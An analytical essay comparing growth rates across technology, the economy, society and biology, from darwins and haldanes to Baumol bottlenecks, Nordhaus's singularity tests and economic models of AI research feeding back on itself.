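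The method expresses how unusual a change is as a probability, so changes can be compared across measures with different units. It does not give a growth rate for society to compare with those of chips or GDP, because the indices of democracy and inequality have arbitrary zeros.

These probabilities depend on strong assumptions. Each country has only one history, so the researchers had to pool them all and assume that countries in the same state face the same odds. The model also predicts a country's next step from its present state alone, although two countries in the same state may have reached it by very different routes. Errors in the data or gaps in the model, rather than an outside cause, could also make a change appear unlikely. Because the scores cover only one or two steps at a time, they can miss a country that moves far from its expected course through many small changes, each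 ordinary by itself.

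## How wide the gaps are once measuring periods are matched

The share of Americans who always felt rushed rose from 24% in 1965 to 34% in 2004. In a different survey, it fell from 31% in 2004 to 22% in 2016. In log-odds, the share rose by 0.013 a year for 39 years, then fell by 0.039 a year for 12. Between the first figure and the last, 51 years apart, it fell by only 0.002 a year, by far the lowest rate of the three, because the rise and the fall nearly cancelled out.

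Most AI records cover a few years, opinion surveys a few decades and economic history several centuries, so part of the gap between a fast domain and a slow one may come from the different lengths of their records.

### Why short periods give higher rates

Let R be the growth rate of a measure x over a period of T years, ignoring whether x rose or fell. How R varies with T depends on how x moves. Under steady exponential growth at rate g, ln x changes by gT, so R equals g over any period. If ln x follows a random walk, each year's change is independent of the last and equally likely to be up or down. Many of these changes cancel, so the typical change in ln x over T years is s√T, where s is the typical change in one year, and R is about s/√T. If x fluctuates around a fixed level, it is typically no further from its starting point after a century than after a few years. The typical change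 in ln x is therefore a constant, c, and R is about c/T.

Suppose ln x typically changes by 0.1, or about 10%, in the first year in each case:

| Period | R, steady growth | R, random walk | R, fluctuation around a fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 years | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.01 |
| 100 years | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A single year of data can't distinguish these three cases. After a century, steady growth has multiplied x by 22,000, a random walk has typically moved it by a factor of 2.7, and the fluctuating quantity is still about 10% from where it started.

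Palaeontologists use the pattern to classify change in fossils. On logarithmic scales, a plot of R against T has a slope of 0 for steady change, −0.5 for a random walk and −1 for fluctuation around a fixed level. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) applied this to 233 fossils of humans and their relatives from the past 3.2 million years and found a slope of −0.71. Over the whole span, brain size changed by about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. Extrapolated to a single generation, the rate is 0.15, more than a thousand times as high. When Gingerich averaged the fossils over 100,000-year intervals, he found two phases of steady growth between phases with little change. The coarseness of the data can therefore affect both the kind of change a researcher finds and its speed.

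Measurement error, like real fluctuation, makes rates look higher over short periods. An error in x is no larger over a short period than over a long one, but dividing it by a short period turns it into a high rate. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, tested how much this matters in five biological datasets, ranging from DNA changes to extinctions. They randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the time periods, which destroyed any real link between the two. Rates still fell as periods got longer, much as before. In the largest dataset, with 5,886 observations, a formula fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in rates, compared with an average of 85.6% for formulas fitted to shuffled data.

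That result weakens a popular biological explanation. *Fluctuating selection* also describes rates that fall roughly as one over the measuring period, and attributes them to natural selection keeping species close to a slowly moving optimum. Selection could well do this, but a slope near −1 is poor evidence for it if random errors produce the same slope.

Small errors in economic statistics also distort growth rates more over short periods. Revising American growth for the third quarter of 2026 from 3.4% to 4.3% a year raised estimated output by only about 0.2%. An error of that size would change a ten-year average growth rate by 0.02 percentage points.

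### Artefacts and animals in darwins

Biologists have long measured change over very different periods, so their methods are useful for comparing other domains. One of their units, the darwin, is the logarithmic growth rate per million years. An economy that grows by 2% a year has a rate of 19,800 darwins, and growth at the pace of Moore's law is about 351,000 darwins.

In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) used darwins to test the common assumption that culture evolves faster than animals do. He collected 573 rates from the archaeological literature, mostly for North American objects. They cover features such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots, the diameter of clay pipe stems and the depth of pit houses. He compared these with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals, leaving out animals in laboratories and in places people had disturbed.

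The average was 4,709 darwins for artefacts and 3,187 for animals. These averages mean little, because both samples mix short periods with very long ones. Perreault therefore fitted a line to the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the period, with an adjustment for the fact that many rates came from the same study. With T in millions of years, the results were

artefacts: ln R = 1.71 − 0.599 ln T

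animals: ln R = −1.378 − 0.793 ln T

We can use these lines to compare the two at any period. In the table, the rates for one year and 1,000 years are Perreault's, and the others are calculated from the formulas.

| Period | Artefacts (darwins) | Animals (darwins) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 21,989 | 14,707 | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 5,470 | 2,330 | 2.3 |
| 100 years | 1,380 | 375 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 years | 348.5 | 60.9 | 5.7 |

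The lines cross at about a month and a half, when both artefacts and animals typically change by 1%. Over a year, artefacts change by 2.2% and animals by 1.5%. Over 1,000 years, artefacts change by 42% and animals by 6%. The slope for artefacts is close to that of a random walk, while the slope for animals is nearer to that of fluctuation around a fixed level. So although artefacts change faster in a given year, their lead comes more from their changes being reversed less often.

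The one-year ratio is the least reliable of these figures. A 2% error in comparing two arrowhead lengths, from sampling and measurement combined, would by itself produce a rate of 20,000 darwins over one year, almost as high as the typical rate for that period. Over 1,000 years, the same error would produce a rate of 20 darwins, compared with a typical rate of 348.5.

Perreault also concludes that differences in measuring period explain at least part of the apparent acceleration of material culture. In his data, artefacts ten times as old changed at a little over half the rate. But archaeologists can usually date recent objects more closely, so recent rates tend to cover shorter periods, which would raise them even if the pace of change had been constant. The same caution applies to comparing a growth rate averaged over a million years of hunting with one from the past decade.

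He also calculated change per generation, using 20 years for humans and leaving out fossils. By this measure, artefacts changed faster than animals over every period in the data. His coefficients imply that artefacts changed about 35 times as fast over one year, mostly because human generations are much longer than the animals'. That ratio is rough because the standard errors and significance levels printed for this test are inconsistent with each other.

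Sudden changes may be missing from the artefact data. Archaeologists often cannot tell a rapid change of style from the arrival of a new population, so they can easily exclude the fastest shifts by mistake. Perreault doubts whether the results extend to social norms, institutions or modern information technology. The length of an arrowhead is a poor measure of how well it works. Arrowheads have an optimal length, whereas engineers always want more computations per dollar, so we should expect trends in arrowhead length to reverse more often than trends in computations per dollar.

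### Songs, cars and novels in haldanes

A later study found no lead for culture at all. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues (2020) followed four kinds of cultural product:

| Product | Number | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Songs in the US Billboard Hot 100 | 17,094 | 1960–2010 |
| Car models sold in the United States | 2,210 | 1950–2010 |
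| American, Irish and English novels | 2,203 | 1840–1890 |
| Clinical articles in the *British Medical Journal* | 170,577 | 1960–2008 |

One study tracked dozens of traits for each type of cultural product, such as loud guitars in songs, engine power in cars, and the topics of novels and articles. It compared how fast these traits changed with the rates for Darwin's finches, a snail and two moths. The cultural products changed about as fast as the animals.

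Lambert and colleagues measured change in haldanes:

rate in haldanes = ln(x₂ / x₁) / (σ × number of generations)

where σ is the standard deviation of ln x within the population. A haldane is one standard deviation of change per generation. *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals* notes that darwins need only published averages, while haldanes also need the spread of the population and the length of a generation, which are often unknown. It adds that haldanes can avoid the problem of rates falling with the period. Gingerich's brain sizes show that they do not always do so, since those rates were in haldanes and still fell more than a thousandfold.

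Dividing by the standard deviation gives higher rates to populations whose members are alike. Suppose the average car becomes 10% longer and the standard deviation of car length is about 20%, so the change is half a standard deviation. If finches' beaks also become 10% longer but their standard deviation is only 5%, the change is two standard deviations. Over the same period, the two rates would be equal in darwins, but the beaks' rate would be four times as high in haldanes. Pop songs and novels vary a great deal within any one year, which lowers their rates in haldanes.

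The choice of animals also affects the comparison. Biologists had studied these populations in the hope of seeing evolution happen within decades, so their rates of change are close to the upper limit for animals. Perreault's sample was much broader. His regression lines show artefacts changing about three times as fast as typical animals over fifty years, and comparing artefacts with unusually fast animals instead could easily remove a lead of that size.

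In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objects that the animals have generations of about a year, and argues that culture should be compared with a species that lives as long as we do. Leroi replies that songs also have "offspring", the songs they inspire, and that about a year is a reasonable generation for them. He agrees that even the slowest of these cultural products evolves faster than human bodies.

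They therefore differ mainly in what they divide by. Perreault's choice suits studying how much culture helps a long-lived species adapt. Change per year is more useful for comparing domains, and setting a generation to one year for both songs and moths comes close to that. On this basis, much of popular culture seems to change no faster than a quickly evolving moth.

Reversals are a large part of the reason. Leroi describes guitar rock going out of fashion, then sounding fresh again and returning to the charts. Much of the change measured over one year therefore disappears when measured over fifty. Cosmos' *Modern culture isn’t evolving that quickly* quotes the study's explanation that "some constraining force" limits long-term change. Leroi also told Inside Science that the researchers had no data on computers or mobile phones, and that computers would almost certainly turn out to change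 very fast compared with animals. The study is therefore evidence about taste and subject matter, and provides little evidence about the performance of technology.

### Price's doubling times

Comparisons of growth rates across science and society go back at least to Derek de Solla Price, who studied the history of science quantitatively. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he found that the size of science doubled every 10 to 15 years, and listed doubling times for other measures. *Re* (Hanson, 1998), a mailing-list post about whether growth would stay slow, quotes Price's figures for science. The doubling times below for electricity, telephone calls and accelerators come from *Big and Small* (2010), which draws on Price's work.

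| Measure | Doubling time | Growth rate (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific work of very high quality | about 20 years | 0.035 |
| Scientific journals | 15 years | 0.046 |
| Scientists or publications, counted broadly | 10 years | 0.069 |
| Power consumption | 10 years | 0.069 |
| Overseas telephone calls | 5 years | 0.139 |
| Beam energy of particle accelerators | 2 years | 0.347 |

The fastest measure grows ten times as fast as the slowest, and science grows half as fast under a strict definition as under a loose one. The measuring periods differ greatly. Price's journal series began around 1730, whereas particle accelerators had existed for only about thirty years when he wrote.

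A small difference in doubling time produces a very large difference in total growth over a series as long as Price's. Hanson first claimed that academic knowledge had doubled every decade for about 150 years. A correspondent objected that this would mean roughly 32,000 times as many papers a year as in 1848. Hanson then checked the book and found that journals doubled every 15 years, which implies only about a 1,000-fold increase over the same period. De Solla Price gave the same doubling time for journals in *The Chicago lectures* and put their growth at 5% a year.

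Pendlebury notes in *Science's Go-Go Growth* that Price knew such growth was unsustainable. According to *Growth of global science* (2026), Price expected science to run out of resources to expand in the twenty-first century.

### Technology, the economy and society over matched periods

It is fairer to compare measurements that cover periods of similar length, so the next table groups them that way. Rates for attitudes and laws are in log-odds, and scientific journals represent science as an institution. All rates show the size of a change regardless of its direction.

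| Length of period | Domain | Measure | Dates | Rate (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 years | Technology | Frontier training compute | 2020–2026 | 1.61 |
| | Technology | Length of tasks AI can complete | 2019–2025 | 1.29 |
| | Technology | Efficiency of AI training | 2019–2026 | 0.94 |
| | Economy | US output per hour | 2019–2026 | 0.023 |
| | Economy | US output per hour | 2007–2019 | 0.015 |
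| | Society | US states with accident compensation laws | 1912–1922 | 0.41 |
| | Society | Americans' trust in the federal government | 1964–1974 | 0.18 |
| | Society | Americans who always feel rushed | 2004–2016 | 0.039 |
| About 40 to 80 years | Technology | Transistors on a chip | since 1975 | 0.35 |
| | Technology | Fuel efficiency of new US cars | 1973–2014 | 0.025 |
| | Technology | US corn yields | since 1950 | 0.020 |
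| | Economy | US output | since 1947 | 0.031 |
| | Economy | US output per hour | since 1947 | 0.022 |
| | Society | Approval of interracial marriage | 1958–2021 | 0.094 |
| | Society | Americans who always feel rushed | 1965–2004 | 0.013 |
| About two centuries | Technology | Light that an hour's work can buy | 1800–1992 | 0.056 |
| | Economy | US output per person | since 1820 | 0.017 |
| | Society | Scientific journals | about 1730–1960 | 0.046 |

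The fastest rate is about 108 times the slowest over periods of around a decade, 27 times over roughly half a century, and about three times over two centuries. The fastest technology changed about 70 times as fast as output per hour in the most recent decade and 16 times as fast over half a century.

Reversals explain little of this narrowing. Training compute and American output have both mostly gone up, and growth in output per hour since 2019 is close to its average since 1947. A more important reason is that very fast growth does not last. If training compute grew at its recent rate for six years and then at the pace of Moore's law for another 44, its average growth rate over the fifty years would be 0.50, less than a third of its initial rate. Short records can cover a technology's fastest years, while only moderate growth can continue for two centuries. The computing industry is also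 too young to appear in the oldest group, which has only three measures.

A ranking with technology first, the economy second and society last fails at all three timescales. Over 40 to 80 years, the three domains' rates of change overlap. Approval of interracial marriage changed faster than American output, and both changed faster than the fuel efficiency of cars. Over 6 to 12 years, the rates do not overlap, but all three social measures changed faster than output per hour. Over two centuries, scientific journals grew faster than output per person.

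The log-odds scale makes the social rates look somewhat high because it adds the growth of one side to the decline of the other. For interracial marriage, the share who approved grew at 0.050 a year and the share who did not approve shrank at 0.044, for a total of 0.094. Even 0.044 is above the growth rate of output. However, pollsters and historians tend to keep records of attitudes and laws that changed a great deal, and nobody has drawn a random sample of social attitudes to find the typical rate.

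The AI figures are just as unrepresentative of technology as a whole. In the patent study by Singh and colleagues, more than half of the technologies are predicted to improve by less than 12.5% a year, or 0.118 in logarithmic terms. A typical technology may therefore improve no more than about five times as fast as output per hour has grown since 1947. The gap of 70-fold or more applies only to AI and a few other fast-moving fields.

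### What the gaps become after ten years

If two measures start level and grow at rates g₁ and g₂, their ratio after T years is

e^((g₁ − g₂)T)

The ratio of the growth rates can stay constant while the ratio of the levels becomes enormous.

| Change per year | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 |
| 25% | 9.3 |
| 42% | 33 |
| 4.5-fold | 3.4 million |

The first rate is typical of a rich economy, and the second is faster than that of about five in six of the patented technologies. If support for a view grew as fast as approval of interracial marriage did, it would rise from 50% to 72% in the same ten years.

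Errors in annual growth rates also compound. Epoch AI's confidence interval for the growth of training compute is four- to sixfold a year. Over ten years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about one million, and sixfold growth multiplies it by about 60 million.

The formula is valid only for growth that persists. The typical artefact in Perreault's data changes by 2.2% in a year. If a 5-centimetre arrowhead grew at that rate every year, it would be about 180,000 kilometres long after 1,000 years. In his long-period data, the typical change over that time is 42%, or about 2 centimetres for the arrowhead.

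### The claim that AI labour grows 500 times faster

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes a well-known comparison between AI and human growth. It says the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing "more than 500x faster" than that of humans, and predicts that research will accelerate greatly once the two totals are similar.

The calculation starts from the number of AI systems of a given ability that companies could run. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that running a model of fixed ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year, and that the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Multiplying the two gives 25-fold growth a year. For humans, they use the number of researchers, which grows by at most 4% a year. A 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400%, and

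2,400% / 4% = 600

In logarithmic growth rates, the comparison is

ln 25 / ln 1.04 = 3.219 / 0.0392 = 82

The same figures give a ratio of 600 to 1 or 82 to 1, because a ratio of percentage increases depends on the period they cover. Monthly percentages give 94 to 1, and percentages per decade give about 200 trillion to 1. The doubling times, 2.6 months for AI labour and nearly 18 years for human researchers, also differ 82-fold. "More than 500 times faster" is therefore true of yearly percentage increases but misleading as a general statement about speed.

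The inputs are uncertain too. The tenfold fall in running costs comes from prices for matching GPT-3.5 on one test, and prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the figure by arguing that doubling effective training compute roughly halves running costs. But a footnote gives a weaker relation, based on research on the best size for a model: halving running costs takes four times as much effective compute. Tenfold growth in effective compute would then make models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run, and AI labour would grow about eightfold a year. The ratio of its growth to that of human researchers would fall to about 170 in percentages and 53 in logarithmic terms.

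Other choices raise the ratio. Including the threefold yearly gain that Anthropic informally attributes to improvements after pretraining makes the growth 75-fold. That triples the percentage ratio to 1,850 but raises the logarithmic ratio only to 110. Comparing against human labour as a whole also gives a higher ratio, because it grows more slowly than the number of researchers. World population grows by about 1% a year, and 25-fold growth is about 320 times as fast as that in logarithmic terms.

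Counting equally able systems may also understate progress, because developers can use extra computing power to run better models. As an example of ability outweighing numbers, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of players, who voted on moves suggested by four strong players. But they acknowledge that people could disagree about whether research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers. A thousand copies of one model may have many of the same ideas.

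The claim is weakest as a prediction. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the ratio to hold until AI research effort matches human research effort, and to continue after that. Yet in their moderate scenario, in which AI does not speed up its own development, AI research effort grows a hundred billion-fold in a decade, or an average of 12.6-fold a year. That is 290 times the growth rate of human research effort when both are measured as annual percentages, and 65 times when both are measured logarithmically.

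Their broader argument does not need a ratio of 500. Suppose AI systems currently contribute 1% as much research effort as humans do. At 25-fold yearly growth against 4%, they would draw level in

ln 100 / (3.219 − 0.039) = 1.4 years

At eightfold growth, it would take 2.3 years. Over the following year, total research effort would grow 13-fold in the first case and about 4.5-fold in the second, compared with less than 5% a year now.

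## What happens when fast and slow domains depend on each other

A chip factory needs electricity, a power station needs chips, and both need builders, permits and customers. Looking at each sector's growth rate separately leaves out these links. If sectors depend on each other closely enough, the slow ones may speed up or the fast ones may slow down until the gap between their growth rates closes.

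### How coupled sectors come to grow together

The economist Wassily Leontief described an economy by what each industry buys from the others. In the version of the model that Sandberg presents, X(t) lists the outputs of all sectors in year t. The matrix A gives the materials each sector uses up per unit of output, and the matrix B gives the equipment and buildings it needs per unit. Households get what is left:

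Y(t) = X(t) − AX(t) − B[X(t+1) − X(t)]

If an economy with a single sector reinvests everything, Y is zero and the growth rate is (1 − A)/B. For example, if the sector uses up half its output as materials and needs five units of equipment for each unit of yearly output, it grows by 0.5/5, or 10% a year.

With many sectors, all of them can grow at one common rate, g, if their outputs satisfy

(1 − A)⁻¹BX = X/g

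where 1 now stands for the identity matrix. Multiplying X by the matrix (1 − A)⁻¹B changes its size but not its proportions. Mathematicians call such an X an eigenvector and the factor 1/g its eigenvalue. If every sector directly or indirectly supplies every other, only the largest eigenvalue gives positive outputs in all sectors, so it sets the common growth rate. (Sandberg's printed solution has a sign error and uses the largest eigenvalue of a different matrix, which can require negative output in some sectors.)

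This shows that a common growth rate exists, but not that an economy will reach it. In a simpler model, the growth rates do converge. Suppose computing would grow by 50% a year on its own and the rest of the economy by 2%, and each also gains a tenth of the other's size every year. If both start at 1, the rest of the economy grows by 12% in the first year, 37% in the sixth and 49% in the eleventh. Computing's growth slows from 60% in the first year, and both rates approach 52%, which is again the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that links them.

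*Technology networks* (2017) applies similar mathematics to fields of invention that stimulate one another. Growth is exponential only if the links form a closed loop. In a chain where field 1 stimulates field 2 and field 2 stimulates field 3, but nothing stimulates field 1, activity grows linearly in field 2 and with the square of time in field 3. If field 3 also stimulates field 1, all three grow exponentially. If each field stimulates both of the others, they grow at twice that rate.

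In practice, gaps between growth rates can last for decades. Transistor counts have grown by about 42% a year since 1975, while American output has grown by about 3%. One possible reason is that the slow sector gets little from the fast one. In the two-sector example, if computing added nothing to the rest of the economy, the rest would grow by 2% a year for ever. If a 1% rise in computing raised other output by only 0.05%, the two could be tightly linked and still grow at rates that differ 20-fold. Leontief's model also assumes that a product needs a fixed amount of each input, whereas firms now use far more computation per dollar of output than they did in 1975. A slow sector can therefore depend on a fast one despite a lasting gap, but the gap suggests that more of the fast input does little for the slow sector.

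### Bottlenecks

In the two-sector example, the fast sector pulls up the slow one because their contributions add together. The earlier estimate of total research effort also added AI researchers to human ones, which assumes that each can do the other's work. But many inputs are complements. For example, a restaurant with ten times as many ovens and the same number of cooks does not serve ten times as many meals.

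Suppose production needs two inputs, x and y, which both start at 1. Input x doubles every year and y grows by 2% a year. After ten years, x is 1,024 and y is 1.22. Output is

output = [(x^ρ + y^ρ) / 2]^(1/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is −1, this is the harmonic mean. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and when ρ is 1 it is the ordinary average.

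| How the inputs combine | ρ | Output after ten years | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong complements (harmonic mean) | −1 | 2.4 | 35% | 2.1% |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 35 | 43% | 43% |
| Perfect substitutes (ordinary average) | 1 | 513 | 51% | almost 100% |

The same two inputs can therefore raise output 2.4-fold or 513-fold. With strong complements, output grows quickly at first but can never exceed twice the slow input, y. After ten years, output would be only 0.1% higher if x quadrupled every year instead of doubling, but 21% higher if y grew by 4% a year instead of 2%.

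Economists usually describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how strongly buyers shift from one input or product to another when relative prices change. It is 0.5 for the harmonic mean, 1 for the geometric mean and infinite for perfect substitutes.

The economist William Baumol described a bottleneck of this kind in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago. But musicians' wages have to keep up with wages in industries where productivity is rising, or musicians will leave for other work. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. If people keep buying the services that have become more expensive, those services take a growing share of spending, and economic growth slows overall.

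Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, gives a formula for this. If productivity grows at rate h₁ in an information sector and h₂ in a handicrafts sector, the ratio of their shares of spending changes at the rate

(σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂)

Suppose the two sectors start with equal shares, h₁ is 10% a year, h₂ is zero and σ is 0.5. The ratio then falls by 5% a year, and after fifty years information has less than 8% of spending. Overall growth drops from 5% to 0.8% a year, although productivity growth has not slowed in either sector. If σ were above 1, information's share would rise and growth would approach 10%.

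Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, production consists of many tasks that need each other, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. Growth then depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. We can see why by letting s be the share of the work that needs the slow input:

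output = 1 / [(1 − s)/x + s/y]

When s is 50%, this is the harmonic mean, and output after ten years is 2.4. Output reaches 12 if s is 10%, and 109 if s is 1%. Taking work away from the slow input raises output much more than making the fast input faster.

Automation can also produce steady growth. If firms automate 5% of the remaining work each year, output in this example eventually grows by about 7% a year, however fast x grows. Aghion and his co-authors similarly find that growth can stay constant when firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks. This could explain why growth has been fairly steady over a long history of automation. But if machines could do every task, the slow term would disappear and growth could accelerate without limit.

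In a review of the economics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this growth but might not be enough to cause it by itself.

### Nordhaus's tests

Whether information technology can replace other inputs is partly an empirical question. In 1965, the computer scientist and economist Herbert Simon predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person can, but expected no great acceleration in productivity. Nordhaus argues that these predictions are inconsistent, because productivity probably would accelerate greatly if computers could duplicate people.

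In Nordhaus's model, firms produce output with labour and information capital, such as computers and software. Labour is constant, the productivity of information capital grows by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 1.25. Capital's share of income rises slowly, and after about 70 years economic growth rises steeply. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the paper, points out that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. Wages also grow very quickly, although workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

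Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year and looked for early signs of it in American data:

| Expected sign | What the data showed | Found? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods with fast-falling prices | The share fell slightly | No |
| Productivity growth rises | No acceleration from 1949 to 2014 | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Yes |
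| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% | No |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Up from about 5% in 1960 to 10% in 2012 | Yes |
| Wage growth rises | Down from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | No |

Even the two positive results implied that the singularity was far off. In the model, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income, which would happen around 2100 if capital's share kept rising at its recent pace. Information capital would take about 220 years to make up 80% of the capital stock if the log-odds of its share kept rising at their 1960–2012 rate. Errors in price statistics do not change these dates much, because both shares are measured in current dollars. Nordhaus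 concluded that the singularity was not near, but called this tentative and recommended repeating the tests.

Later data have changed some of the results, but not decisively. American productivity growth has picked up since late 2019, but only to about its average since 1947. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. The executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. Spending on data centres has added to information capital, but heavy investment alone does not show that computers can replace other inputs.

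There is stronger evidence of replacement inside AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Anthropic also reports that by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of its research and development work with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. Nordhaus's tests would barely register this, because AI companies employ so few of the country's workers. The tests detect economy-wide change well, but they are likely to give a late warning of change that starts in one small industry.

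### Feedback loops in AI research

AI research could also speed itself up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, represents it as a network. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, and the strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. If these two links have elasticities of 0.8 and 0.5, the loop has a strength of 0.4.

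Algorithms also affect further progress directly, usually by making the next improvement harder to find. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on research) > 1

where the effects are elasticities. Above 1, algorithmic efficiency grows ever faster even if companies add no people or chips. Below 1, growth fades unless they keep adding them.

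To estimate how close AI research is to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition as

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They set it at 1 because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 comes from Epoch AI's capabilities index, which rises by about 4.5 points (6.5 × 0.693) with each doubling of training compute. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each extra point on the index.

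Their estimate of the actual gain is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and

4^(1/16) = 1.09

At this rate, the product in the condition is about 0.56, which is below the threshold. If the elasticities stay constant, the loop still eventually multiplies the growth from extra people and chips by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3.

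The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in these figures. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. These would lower the threshold to between 13% and 8%, so the highest estimate would put AI research just past it. Other errors probably make AI research look closer to the threshold than it is. Workers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But the 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, so the current figure may be higher. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely approaching the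 threshold.

Beyond that point, progress could speed up quickly. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI fully automated its own research and the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, provided nothing else slowed it down. But they note that experiments may need more computing power as models grow, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more no matter how capable the researchers are.

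Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without a matching acceleration in economic output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities are enough for the feedback loop in which AI improves the algorithms used to build better AI. AI could become extremely good at optimising code, where a computer can check the result in seconds, and improve far more slowly at work whose results are hard to verify.

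The loop could also stall within AI research. Suppose training needs two processes and AI can improve only one of them. If total compute is the sum of what the two processes use, overall efficiency follows a harmonic mean, as in the two-input example. It grows quickly until the process that AI cannot improve uses nearly all the compute. Progress therefore speeds up only temporarily, even if the loop started above its threshold.

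### Loops between sectors

Feedback loops can also run through the wider economy. More capable AI raises output, higher output pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. In this model, growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

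Two feedback loops that would each slow down alone can accelerate when they reinforce each other. Suppose software research and hardware research each have a loop of strength 0.8, below the threshold of 1 needed for acceleration. If progress in each also helps the other with an elasticity of 0.3, the combined strength is the largest eigenvalue of the network, 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and both accelerate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this reasoning to rival laboratories, which share software, hire each other's staff and learn from each other's publications. The industry as a whole can pass the threshold even if no single laboratory does, so measuring one company's internal loop may understate how close the industry is to it.

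In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation of research in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. This is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is still below its threshold, because Davidson and colleagues start from full automation, whereas the 9% describes AI that still works alongside people. In Davidson and colleagues' model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. That condition is hard to check in advance because nobody has good data on which research tasks will be automated last.

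The economic loop is also weak at present when measured by GDP. It is stronger inside AI companies, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more computing power. But these companies depend on slower sectors for buildings, power and permission. The Economist, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, counted at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Local politics can therefore slow the growth of computing power, one of the fastest-growing quantities in technology.

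### People and institutions as the slow input

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the term "asymmetric acceleration" for technology speeding up while people and institutions do not. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if everything in history had happened ten times as fast, the same events would have taken less time, but speeding up technology alone is like slowing down everything else. They ask readers to imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening while people were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. People would have to make the same decisions with far less time to understand them.

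If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. That is one participant's judgement of one crisis, but it suggests that having less time can change what people decide.

Rules require some delays. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, however quickly a vaccine is designed. Its committee met to consider Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results.

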